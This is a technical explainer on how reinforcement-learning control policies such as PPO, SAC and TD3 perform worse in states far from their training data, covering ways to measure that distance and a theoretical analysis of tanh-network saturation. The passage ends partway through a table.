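# How reinforcement-learning agents degrade as test states move away from the training distribution

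## Trained control policies and the states they learn from

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts on a system, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In continuous control the actions are real numbers, such as the torques of a robot's motors. The agent's training data come only from situations that its own attempts produce. A trained agent can therefore perform well for thousands of steps and still fail when it starts from a pose it has rarely or never encountered. Outside the laboratory, shoves, slippery floors and handovers from human operators halfway through a movement can put a robot in such poses.

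### A simulated walker

A common test system is the simulated two-legged robot in *Walker2D*, a task in the Gymnasium software library. The robot moves in a vertical plane and has a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet. Its state at any moment consists of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, six joint angles, and nine velocities. An action is a set of six torques, each between −1 and 1, and the agent chooses a new action every 0.008 seconds. The reward at each step is 1 point for staying upright plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode ends when the torso's height is outside the range of 0.8 to 2.0 metres, when the torso tilts by more than 1 radian (about 57 degrees), or after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds. The system is small compared with the robot in Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, which has 348 observed numbers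 and 17 actuators.

The policy is the function, here a neural network, that turns a state into an action. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. A walker that runs at 4 metres per second for the full eight seconds scores about 5,000, and one that falls after 100 steps scores less than a tenth of that. During training, algorithms usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. With the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for a little over a third of its full value.

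Most algorithms also learn a value function, an estimate of the return still to come. The version written $Q^\pi(s,a)$ gives the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the policy's action there. Training uses the right-hand side as the target for the left, so an error in the estimate for one state leaks into the estimates for the states before it. As Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, point out, each update reduces the error on a small batch of data and guarantees nothing about errors outside that batch.

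### How PPO, SAC and TD3 learn

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which learns from fresh data. Several copies of the simulator run the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm makes several passes of gradient ascent over this batch and then collects a new one with the updated policy. For each sampled action it computes the ratio $\rho$ between the action's probability under the new policy and under the old, and an advantage $\hat{A}$, which estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. It then maximises the batch average of

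$$\min\left(\rho\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clipping removes any incentive to change the probability of a sampled action by more than 20 per cent on one batch. The objective is averaged over sampled states only. Updates also change the policy in other states, because all states share the same network weights, but the objective doesn't measure whether those changes are improvements. PPO explores by sampling actions from a Gaussian distribution around the network's output. An entropy bonus, which rewards keeping that distribution wide, is optional, and Schulman and colleagues did not use one in their simulated-robot benchmark.

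In SAC the spread is part of the goal. The algorithm, as described by Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, maximises

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)\sim\rho_\pi}\left[r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\right],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the action distribution, $\rho_\pi$ the distribution of states and actions that the policy produces, and $\alpha$ a weight that the algorithm tunes until the average entropy meets a target. SAC learns off-policy, meaning that it reuses data from earlier versions of itself. It stores every transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer of a million entries and draws random batches of 256 from it.

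TD3, the algorithm of Fujimoto and colleagues, also learns from a replay buffer, which in their experiments held the agent's entire history. Its policy is deterministic, so it always chooses the same action in a given state. To explore, the agent first takes purely exploratory actions (for 1,000 steps with the walker), then adds Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.1 to every action the policy chooses. Like SAC, TD3 trains two value networks and uses the lower of their two estimates. It does this because a policy trained to seek high estimated value also seeks states and actions whose value is overestimated. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that accumulated error can give arbitrarily bad states a high value.

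The three algorithms also differ in how they keep actions within the permitted range. PPO's Gaussian is unbounded, so implementations usually clip actions that fall outside the range. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, part of the manual for the Stable-Baselines3 library, calls this clipping a "bandage". SAC and TD3 pass the network's output through the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, and then rescale the result to the task's limits.

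In *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, Raffin (2025) traced a complete training failure to the way SAC bounds its actions. A popular four-legged robot task allowed actions between −100 and 100. PPO begins with a standard deviation of 1 and was barely affected, with more than 99.9 per cent of its actions between −5 and 5 after training. SAC scaled its output to the whole range, moved the legs wildly and learned nothing. It solved the task after Raffin cut the range to about 3 per cent of its original size, copied the shape of PPO's network and reduced the initial exploration. Some versions of PPO, such as the one in the Brax simulator, squash their actions as SAC does. A gap between "PPO" and "SAC" in unfamiliar states may therefore reflect how actions are bounded as well as the learning rule.

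### The distribution of visited states

Start a policy many times from its usual pose and it will produce some states often and most states never. The visited-state distribution records these frequencies. A discounted version, common in theory, gives early steps more weight:

$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t = s).$$

*Curious Explorer* (2021) notes in a proof that the transition probabilities (the physics), the distribution of starting states, and the policy together determine the distribution of trajectories. A change in any of them can lead the agent into states it was not trained on.

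The training distribution describes how often each state occurred in the data, and it depends on the algorithm. For PPO, it stays close to the current policy's visited-state distribution, because each batch is newly collected with that policy. For SAC and TD3, it is a mixture over all the past policies whose transitions are still in the buffer, and it can be broad. *Live in the Moment* (2022) plotted the states and actions that successive policies visited on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and found that they differed greatly between stages of training. The buffer of a finished SAC agent may well hold states that the agent no longer visits, though the agent won't necessarily still handle them well.

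As a policy improves, the range of states it visits narrows. An untrained walker falls within moments, and in many ways. Once it finds a gait that keeps it up, an episode lasts the full 1,000 steps and consists mostly of one repeated cycle. If those steps take eight seconds and a stride takes half a second, the walker passes 16 times through nearly the same 60 or so states. Almost all new data then come from that cycle. The standard update rules average over visited states, so they mainly improve the actions inside the cycle. The gait becomes more regular, and stumbles, the main source of other states, become rarer, which narrows the data further. Early in training, the range can also widen for a while, since a robot that always falls at once never reaches the middle of a stride. The narrowing begins after the agent has found something that works.

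Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, compared the states that trained Humanoid agents visit. They took the two best agents from each of SAC, TD3 and PPO, sampled 5,000 states from 200 runs of each agent, and projected them onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that places similar points close together. The six sets of states hardly overlapped, even for agents that differed only in their random seed. Each agent held its upper body in a different posture. A t-SNE plot exaggerates gaps between clusters and does not preserve distances, so it cannot show how far apart the agents' states were. But the plot makes it plausible that each agent had settled into a small region of the states in which the robot can run.

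SAC's entropy term rewards random actions, which do not necessarily produce wide coverage of states, though Lan and colleagues suspect that the term helps. Noise drawn afresh every 0.008 seconds pushes a joint one way and then the other, and much of it cancels out. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (June 2026) measured action randomness and state coverage separately. Its claims concern the randomness of the policy, but it also estimated the entropy of the visited states, using the distance from each state to its near neighbours in a sample of 50,500 states per training run. Its method showed no consistent improvement over SAC in coverage, and the paper leaves the question open.

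Changing where episodes begin affects coverage more directly. In an experiment in *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, agents that restarted from a wide spread of states improved their policy over larger regions of the state space, much as if they had started from uniformly random states. This result comes from a single environment, but it makes sense because restarts provide data from states the policy would not have reached by itself.

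### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classified states by whether and how an agent could reach them. On-policy states are those the agent encounters with probability greater than some small $\alpha$ when it follows its own policy from the start. Reachable states are those an agent would encounter with probability greater than $\alpha$ under at least one policy. Off-policy states are reachable but not on-policy. Unreachable states are valid states of the system that no policy would lead to from the permitted starting states.

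To each set belongs a kind of generalisation. An agent is good at *repetition* if, in every on-policy state,

$$|\hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta,$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the agent's own estimate of the return to come, $v_\pi$ the return it really obtains on average, $v^*$ the best obtainable, and $\delta$ and $\beta$ small tolerances. The agent must both do nearly as well as possible and predict how well it will do. *Interpolation* imposes the same two conditions on off-policy states, for every possible action in them, and *extrapolation* does so for unreachable states.

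Witty and colleagues use the example of a gridworld, a small board on which the agent starts from a fixed square and earns 1 point for reaching a goal square. Every move takes the agent one column to the right, either straight or diagonally up or down, so it can never reach the upper left corner, the lower left corner or a pocket behind a wall. The goal can still be reached from the upper left corner, so a competent agent placed there should succeed. An agent that keeps a table of values, with one entry per square, could explore enough to visit every reachable square and fill in those entries correctly. It would then pass the tests of repetition and interpolation without having generalised, but it would fail if placed in the upper left corner. Witty and colleagues give this as the reason to test extrapolation separately, especially when the tester has no record of the training episodes and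 cannot tell which off-policy states the agent has already seen.

For the walker, an on-policy state is a moment in its own stride. A moment in another agent's stride, with the torso held at a different angle, is off-policy but reachable. A state in which the walker flies backwards at a speed its motors could never produce is unreachable, though a simulator can put it there. These categories fit continuous control imperfectly, because any exact state has probability zero, so they have to be applied to regions of states, and because nobody can enumerate all policies. The names can also mislead, since "interpolation" here does not mean lying between training points. The unreachable corner of the board is right beside the other squares in the starting column, and an off-policy state can be numerically far from anything the agent has seen.

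### New states, wrong observations and changed physics

Suppose the walker's network receives a torso tilt of 0.3 radians, larger than any in its training data. The robot may really be leaning that far, under the same physics as in training. If it can still recover, a good action exists for this state, but the network may not have learned it. Alternatively, the robot may be upright with a faulty tilt sensor. In that case only the observation is wrong. The state itself occurred in training, and the right action is the one for standing upright.

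The physics of a task can change without producing unusual observations. In versions 2 to 4 of Gymnasium's walker task, the left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. In version 5 both have 1.9, and according to Gymnasium the right foot now slides less and needs more force to move. The same 17 observed numbers can therefore require different torques in versions 4 and 5, and the policy cannot determine the version from them. Witty and colleagues classify changes to the transition function as transfer learning, outside their three kinds of generalisation.

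In practice these cases overlap. A wrong sensor reading leads to a wrong torque, which leads to a strange pose, and altered friction shifts the whole distribution of visited states. A test that adds sensor noise or changes the physics therefore usually puts the agent in new states too, and how much each change contributes is unknown. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a real four-legged robot on flat ground, then had it climb a slope, push through wooden blocks and descend steps. They credited the entropy term for its robustness, but the terrain changed the contact forces as well as the poses, and they ran no agent without the entropy term for comparison. An experiment can isolate the effect of a new state by placing the agent in that state and changing nothing else.

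### What a benchmark score measures

The ordinary benchmark starts every walker episode in nearly the same state. The torso is 1.25 metres up and all joints are straight, plus random offsets of at most 0.005, which is 5 millimetres in height and about a third of a degree in angle. The permitted band of heights is 1.2 metres wide, and the starts cover less than 1 per cent of it. Fujimoto and colleagues tested each agent over 10 such episodes with the exploration noise switched off. Stable-Baselines3 now recommends a similar procedure, usually with 5 to 20 test episodes and preferably with deterministic actions. The simulator adds no randomness of its own, so when actions are deterministic, episodes differ only because of the starting offsets.

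The return from such a test depends on the policy only through the states it visits. Two policies that agree along the usual gait and differ everywhere else get the same score. *Representation of Reinforcement Learning Policies in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2020) uses this to compress policies. Its method replaces the policy with random actions wherever visits fall below a threshold, and a theorem limits the resulting loss of return with high probability. An agent that behaves at random over most of the state space can therefore keep a good score. The benchmark measures what Witty and colleagues call repetition, which they describe as the weakest kind of generalisation.

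Starting episodes from a wider range of states would help, and some newer tests do this. In *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026) start each episode at a random point in the box of training states. They also identify a problem that wider starts don't solve. Nobody knows the optimal policy for a robot like the walker, so a low return from an unusual pose may come from a poor agent or from a pose in which every agent would have fallen.

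## How distance from the training data is measured

A decay curve plots an agent's performance against distance from the training data. Researchers compute this distance in several ways, and different methods can rank the same two states in different orders. The distance also depends on which of the agent's past states a study counts as training data.

### Expansion of a training box

Measurement is easiest when the training states fill a box of known size. Pleiss and colleagues designed artificial tasks with this property. During training, every coordinate of the state stays between 0 and 1. For a test state $s$ they define the expansion level

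$$E(s) = 2\max_i |s_i - 0.5| - 1.$$

The formula uses only the coordinate farthest from the box's centre. The result, $E$, is the fraction by which each side of the box must grow for the box to contain the state. If that coordinate is 1.3, it lies 0.8 from the centre, and $E = 2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$. Each side must grow from 1 to 1.6, which adds 0.3 at each end. $E$ is 0 on the surface of the training box and negative inside it. Pleiss and colleagues divide the region outside into five nested shells, each covering 20 percentage points of expansion.

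Suppose the state has eight coordinates. A state with one coordinate at 1.3 and seven at 0.5 has level 0.6, and so does a state with all eight at 1.3. But the straight-line (Euclidean) distance to the nearest point of the box is 0.30 for the first state and $0.3\sqrt{8} \approx 0.85$ for the second.

This affects whole shells as well as single states. If states are drawn uniformly within each shell in eight dimensions, a state has on average about 1.7 coordinates outside the training range in the 0 to 20 per cent shell and about 4.3 in the 80 to 100 per cent shell. A fall in performance between the two shells could come from larger deviations or from more coordinates deviating at once, and the shell label doesn't distinguish between them. In two dimensions the averages are 1.1 and 1.5, so what a shell label means also depends on how many dimensions the task has.

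The software package for these tasks, *SME-RL*, samples test states between a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate. The user also sets the share of states that must fall inside the training box. This setting matters in eight dimensions because a uniform draw from a box with sides of length 2 would put only 1 state in 256 inside the training box and 57 per cent in the outermost shell.

The expansion level measures distance from the data only if the data fill the box. Pleiss and colleagues prove that their transition rule keeps a uniform distribution uniform. The rule shifts each coordinate by an amount that depends on the action, then folds the result back into the range from 0 to 1 with a zigzag function of slope 2. Any interval of outputs comes from two intervals of inputs, each half as long, so no region gains or loses probability. But the proof assumes a fixed action. A trained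 agent chooses its action based on the state, so the shift varies from state to state, and states may bunch together somewhat after the first step. The starting states are uniformly random, so some data still cover the whole box.

The walker has no such box. A tester could build one from the smallest and largest value of each coordinate in the data, but most of it would be empty. For example, when a joint swings back and forth and its angle and velocity are on comparable scales, a plot of one against the other is roughly a circle of radius 1. The centre of the circle, where the joint is at its middle angle and not moving, is the point deepest inside the box, yet it never occurs in the gait.

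### Distance to the nearest training states

A more direct measure is the distance from the test state to the closest state in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$d(s) = \min_{s_i \in \mathcal{D}} \lVert s - s_i \rVert.$$

The distance to the nearest training state assumes nothing about the shape of the data. If the training states lie around a circle of radius 1, the centre gets a distance of 1 and points on the circle get about 0. But because the measure depends on a single training state, one accidental visit in a million steps is enough to make the surrounding states count as familiar. Using the distance to the tenth or fiftieth nearest state reduces this problem but adds another setting to choose.

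The measure also requires access to the training data and a search through them for every test state. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, consider that search impractical for large datasets, so they train a network to predict distance instead. They work on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset without further trials. For each recorded state, the network learns the average distance between a proposed action and the actions in the data. Unlike the minimum distance, this average can be the same for untried and recorded actions. If half the recorded actions in some state are −1 and half are +1, the average distance is 1 for every action from −1 to +1, including the untried action 0.

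Li and colleagues also use a boundary, the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of training points with non-negative weights that add up to 1. They call points inside the hull interpolated and points outside it extrapolated. These definitions are closer to the everyday meanings of the words than those of Witty and colleagues, which depend on what a policy can reach. Like the box, the hull includes the centre of the loop even though the training points lie only on the loop, because the centre is an average of those points.

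Straight-line distance can also fail to reflect the physics. *No More Pesky Hyperparameters* (2022) gives the example of two positions on either side of a wall. They are close together, but an agent may need a long detour to get from one to the other, and the same action has different effects in each. Similarly, the walker's 17 observed numbers are almost the same whether a foot is 1 millimetre above the floor or pressing on it, but the forces on the leg differ greatly.

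The nearest-neighbour idea extends to whole episodes. *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (2023) strings all the states, actions and rewards of an episode $\tau$ into one long vector $v^\tau$ and defines

$$d_{\min}(\tau,\mathcal{D}) = \min_{\tau'\in\mathcal{D}} \frac{\lVert v^{\tau}-v^{\tau'}\rVert}{\lVert v^{\tau'}\rVert}.$$

A step-by-step measure compares the states of two runs at each time step. It therefore gives a large distance between two runs of the same gait that are half a stride out of phase, even though they pass through the same states.

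### Mahalanobis distance

In a gait, coordinates vary together. The hip and the knee, for instance, may bend at the same time, so that a state with both bent is ordinary and a state with one bent and the other straight is not. Mahalanobis distance takes account of this. It summarises the data by their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and measures

$$M^2(s) = (s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu).$$

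If two coordinates have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the states (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the data vary much more along the first direction than along the second. A test that checks each coordinate separately would miss the difference. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for methods that detect out-of-distribution conditions, includes a fault of this type. The fault shuffles the values of some coordinates over time, so each keeps its usual range and frequencies but no longer has its usual relation to the others.

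Mahalanobis distance takes little compute and, once the mean and covariance are known, doesn't require the training data. However, it assumes that the data form a single elliptical cloud. On the loop, every training state has $M^2 = 2$, while the centre, which is the mean, has $M^2 = 0$. The centre therefore counts as closer than every training state, even though the agent never visited it. Mahalanobis distance also works poorly when some combination of coordinates barely varies in the data, because the inverse of $\Sigma$ becomes very large and small deviations produce large distances. The usual remedy, which Mittag and colleagues adopt, is to add a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$.

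One alternative to fitting a single cloud is to fit several. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) fitted one cloud for each action that a PPO agent could take in Atari video games and measured the distance to the closest cloud. Continuous control has no short list of actions to sort by, so a clustering method has to produce the clouds.

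If a cloud is Gaussian, $M^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the distances a reference scale. For a single 17-dimensional cloud, $M^2$ averages 17 over the training states whatever the shape of the data, but the chi-squared figure of 5 per cent of states above 27.6 holds only for Gaussian data. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version for data with outliers, which inflate $\Sigma$ and so make unusual states look close. This version computes the mean and covariance from the most compact subset of the data, defined as the one of a chosen size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant.

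### Estimated density

Another approach is to estimate how often training produced states near the test state, and to treat rare as far. Kernel density estimation places a small bump $K$ of width $h$ on each of the $n$ training states and adds them up:

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1}{n h^{k}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{s-s_i}{h}\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of coordinates. The score is $-\log(\hat{p}(s)+\epsilon)$, with a tiny $\epsilon$ to avoid the logarithm of zero. The method can follow a loop or several separate clusters, but the result depends heavily on $h$. If the bumps on the loop are Gaussian and wider than about 0.7 of its radius, they overlap so much that the empty centre comes out as the densest point. The constant $\epsilon$ has a side effect too. Once $\hat{p}$ is much smaller than $\epsilon$, every more distant state gets practically the same score, and a decay curve drawn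 against it would squeeze all of them into one place.

Density estimates become poor as the number of coordinates grows, because a fixed amount of data is spread more thinly. A comparison by Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* fits this pattern. They disturbed trained agents' episodes with sensor noise, sensor dropouts, shifted readings and stuck actuators, then calculated how often a score was higher in a disturbed episode than at the same moment in an undisturbed one. Guessing would give 0.5.

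| Task | Numbers per state | Kernel density | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | 0.696 | 0.645 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 0.816 | 0.753 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.769 | 0.890 |
| Ant | 27 | 0.652 | 0.916 |
| Humanoid | 45 | 0.666 | 0.959 |
| Breakout | 128 | 0.693 | 0.797 |

Kernel density did better in the two smallest tasks and worse in the other four, though the tasks differ in much besides size. Three of the four disturbances altered only the recorded observations, so the table compares how well the scores detect faults, not how well they predict an agent's failure. Still, it is good evidence that no single score orders states correctly in every task.

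*DRARL* (2025), a study of automated driving, measures how unlikely a state is given the moments before it, rather than how rare it was in the data. It uses past driving data to predict a batch of possible next states, fits a distribution to them, and calculates the probability that the real state belongs to that distribution. The car's state counts as out-of-distribution when this probability is below a threshold. The study doesn't estimate the density of all states because the state space is continuous and high-dimensional.

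A low-density region contains some training data, whereas a region with no support contains none. The amount of data in a low-density region depends on the size of the dataset, because density measures only the share of the data near a state. If stumbles make up 0.1 per cent of the training states, a dataset of 10,000 states contains 10 of them and a dataset of a million contains 1,000. The density is the same in both, but 1,000 examples may be enough to learn a recovery and 10 probably are not.

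Density methods can also class the standard starting pose as unusual, because it makes up only a thousandth of the data even though every full-length walker episode passes through it. Scores can drift over an episode simply because early and late states differ. When Mittag and colleagues applied 15 detectors to undisturbed episodes, 8 separated the last two thirds from the first third as if something had gone wrong. They therefore compare scores only at matching time steps.

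### Disagreement within an ensemble

Several networks trained on the same task should agree where they had plenty of data and may differ where they had little. In the version that Mittag and colleagues describe, each of $M$ networks learns to predict the next state from a different random resample of the data. The score is the spread of their predictions around the average prediction $\bar{s}'$:

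$$z(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left\lVert \hat{s}'^{(m)} - \bar{s}' \right\rVert^2 .$$

This approach needs no distance formula or search through the data, but it does require training extra networks. It assumes that uncertainty is higher where data are sparse. According to Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, the first practical method for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning relied on the same assumption.

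Disagreement between networks can be a poor measure of distance from the training data. Their predictions may disagree about a state that appears thousands of times in the data because its outcome is hard to predict, as when a foot is about to touch the ground. Their predictions may also agree in a region that none of the networks was trained on, since the networks share an architecture and most of their data. Disagreement also need not keep growing with distance. In networks built from tanh units, the units saturate far from the data, so the predictions and their spread level off.

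SAC and TD3 each have two value networks, but both networks learn from the same batches towards the same target, so their agreement is weak evidence that a state is close to the training data. PPO typically has only one value network. A comparison of the three algorithms would need a separate ensemble, built the same way for each.

Disagreement is also distinct from prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted next state and the actual one. Prediction error can reveal changed physics, but as Mittag and colleagues point out, it can miss that an agent has moved into unfamiliar territory if each step remains predictable. Scores based on states alone have the opposite weakness and can miss a change when each state looks familiar. For example, if a sensor reports the state from ten steps ago, every reading looks normal, and only a method that considers the sequence or the actions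 can detect the delay.

### Scaling and learned features

Except for Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the data, these measures depend on units. The walker's state mixes metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.03 metres for torso height and 3 radians per second for a knee's angular velocity. One test state has the torso 0.3 metres below average, and another has the knee turning 3 radians per second faster than average. The fast-knee state is ten times as far from the average state as the low-torso state in raw units, but dividing each variable by its standard deviation makes the low-torso state ten times as far.

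Dividing by the standard deviation is usually the better choice, but it makes the distance scale depend on the agent. An agent with a very regular gait has small standard deviations, so the same push counts as a larger distance for it than for an agent that wobbles.

Some researchers measure distance between the features a network computes from states, rather than between the raw states. Zhang and colleagues used the layer just before the PPO network's output. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which describes a humanoid robot for shops, uses features from the robot's control policy and measures their Mahalanobis distance to the nearest of several clusters. It argues that training makes these features emphasise differences that matter for control and compress the rest, so the policy is likely to mishandle a state that is distant in feature space.

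The argument is reasonable for states that resemble the training data. But a network learns what to compress from its training data alone, so it may compress a difference that is important in a test state because it was irrelevant during training. Saturation can have the same effect. A tanh unit turns an input of 3 into 0.995 and an input of 30 into 1.000, so a tenfold difference in input almost disappears in the output. Learned features also differ from agent to agent, so a distance of 5 in a PPO network's features isn't comparable to a distance of 5 in a SAC network's. These distances are therefore useful for monitoring one agent but unsuitable as a common scale for comparing agents.

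### Why a t-SNE picture does not measure distance

The t-SNE plot of Humanoid agents by Lan and colleagues cannot show how far apart the agents' states are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) explain why this is true of t-SNE plots in general in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. The method uses an exponential function to convert the squared distances from each point into neighbour weights, then divides the weights by their sum. Adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the plot, because the constant cancels in the division. For example, if two clusters have squared distances of 1 within each and 9 between them, points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 1,000 makes the squared distances 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances become about 31.6 and 31.8. These are nearly equal, but t-SNE still draws the same two separate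 clusters.

Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset with well-separated clusters, there is another with arbitrarily weak separation that can produce exactly the same set of plots. Their construction may need nearly as many dimensions as there are points, so it doesn't prove that the Humanoid plot is misleading.

A t-SNE plot can hide how far an outlier is from the rest of the data. The method widens each point's neighbourhood until it holds a set effective number of neighbours, so even a very remote point gets ordinary weights and lands near other points. In a finished plot of a large dataset, no point can be separated from the rest by more than about 3.3 times their diameter, however remote it really is. In a sample of 5,050 financial records with 50 frauds, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the honest customers, while principal component analysis, a simpler projection, kept most of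 them apart. To measure how far apart two agents' states are, a researcher can compute nearest-neighbour distances in the full state space and compare them with the distances between separate runs of the same agent.

### Which states count as training data

Every definition so far takes a dataset as given. For an agent that learned by trial and error, there are at least three candidates for that dataset: the states its final policy visits, the contents of its replay buffer at the end of training, and every state it ever visited. For example, Mittag and colleagues trained the agent in their benchmark on LunarLander for 210,000 steps with a buffer of 100,000 entries, so more than half of its experience had left the buffer by the end. They then trained the detectors on 30 new episodes of the finished policy, at most 15,000 states, as examples of normal data.

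The choice can reverse which of two test states is farther. Suppose a trained walker keeps its torso tilt between 0.00 and 0.10 radians. Early in training it often fell backwards, reaching tilts down to −0.80, and the buffer still holds the later, milder falls, which reach −0.30. The test states have tilts of 0.30 and −0.50. If the data cover each range densely, the nearest-neighbour distances are as follows.

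| Reference data | Range of tilt | Distance of 0.30 | Distance of −0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States of the final policy | 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Replay buffer | −0.30 to 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Every state visited | −0.80 to 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |

Which tilt is farther from the training data depends on which states count as training data. The backward tilt is farther than the forward tilt from the states the final policy visits. If all states visited during training are counted, the backward tilt lies within the data and the forward tilt is farther. The two tilts are equally far from the states in the replay buffer.

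None of the three is right for every purpose. The final policy's states are the natural reference for warning the operator of a working robot that something unusual is happening. They are also the only states that a tester can regenerate from a published policy without its training records, whereas Nasvytis and colleagues note that detection methods normally assume access to training data. The training history matters more for explaining why a network gives a bad action in some state, because the network's weights come from all of it. However, the states in that history do not all count equally. With one batch of 256 per step, a transition that enters a full million-entry SAC buffer is drawn about 256 times on average before it drops out, whereas PPO uses each transition for a few passes and discards it.

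In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed, known dataset. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) stresses that the learned policy may visit a very different distribution of states from the policy that collected the data. A state the agent visits often can therefore be far from all of its training data.

When a study compares algorithms, an inconsistent reference can make them seem to differ when they don't. Suppose a PPO agent and a SAC agent both have the history in the table, and both fall from a tilt of −0.50. A tester who measures PPO from its final policy's states and SAC from every state it visited would record a PPO failure at distance 0.50 and a SAC failure at distance 0. SAC would look far more fragile, although the two agents behaved identically. The unit box of Pleiss and colleagues avoids this error because it is the same for all agents. However,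 the expansion level does not reflect how much data each agent collected near a given edge of the box.

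## What theory says about policies outside their training states

Theory offers three explanations for why an agent fails in unfamiliar states, and they can all apply at once. The network's architecture may determine its outputs in states where it had no training data. Many policies may fit the training states equally well, so training can find one that is right in those states and wrong elsewhere. Finally, the system's dynamics may amplify small mistakes until no policy can recover.

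### Saturation in tanh networks

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Generalization in Policy Networks*, studied a point mass that must move along a line and stop at a target. Control engineers call this system the double integrator. Its state consists of the position $p$, measured from the target, and the velocity $v$. The action is an acceleration $a$ of at most $\bar a = 5$ in either direction:

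$$\dot p = v, \qquad \dot v = a, \qquad |a| \le \bar a.$$

The fastest way to the target is to accelerate fully and then brake fully. The mass should switch when the remaining distance equals its braking distance, which happens on the curve

$$2\bar a\,p = -\,\mathrm{sign}(v)\,v^2.$$

In a plot of velocity against position, this curve is two half-parabolas that meet at the origin. A mass that starts at rest reaches the curve exactly halfway to the target.

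A tanh network cannot follow the curve indefinitely. Each unit in its first layer computes $\tanh(w\cdot s)$, where $s$ is the state and $w$ the unit's weights. (Zhang and colleagues left out the usual bias terms to simplify the analysis.) If the state has length $l$ and direction $d$, then as $l$ grows,

$$\tanh(l\,w\cdot d)\;\to\;-1,\ 0\ \text{or}\ 1,$$

depending only on the sign of $w\cdot d$. The later layers then receive a pattern of −1s and 1s that contains no information about the state's length. The action can change only where the state's direction crosses a line perpendicular to one of the weight vectors, and every such line is straight and passes through the origin. Close to the origin the units are unsaturated, so the boundary between accelerating and braking can curve there.

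A unit can saturate at moderate distances. In one network that Zhang and colleagues examined, a single unit with weights 0.38 and 0.31 largely determined the acceleration, which changed by 9.15 out of a possible 10 when the state crossed the unit's line. With those weights, the unit reaches 96 per cent of its limit at a distance of only about 4 from its line, while the mass started at a distance of between 10 and 40 from the target.

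Zhang and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 32 units using PPO, SAC, TD3 and TD3's predecessor, DDPG. In every case the boundary curved near the origin and was essentially straight farther out. They plotted only the best agent for each algorithm and starting distance, but the argument for straight boundaries is based on the mathematics of the network. The algorithm still affects the angle of the line because it determines the network's weights.

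### Braking too late

A straight line through the origin crosses the ideal curve at only one other point on each side of the target, so it gives the right braking moment for only one starting distance. Zhang and colleagues do not calculate how far the mass overshoots from other distances, but this follows from the curve. From 10 units away, the mass should start braking 5 units from the target, at a speed of $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$. The line through that point is $v = -1.41p$. From 40 units away, the mass should start braking 20 units from the target, but with this line it starts at 11.9 units. By then its speed is 16.8 and it needs 28.1 units to stop, so it stops 16.3 units past the target.

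In general, if the line is right for a start at distance $D_0$ and the mass starts at rest from a greater distance $D$, it begins to brake at distance

$$q = \frac{D_0}{4}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{8D}{D_0}}-1\right)$$

and overshoots by $D - 2q$. The acceleration limit cancels out. For $D_0 = 10$ the results are as follows.

| Starting distance | Overshoot | Overshoot as a share of the start |
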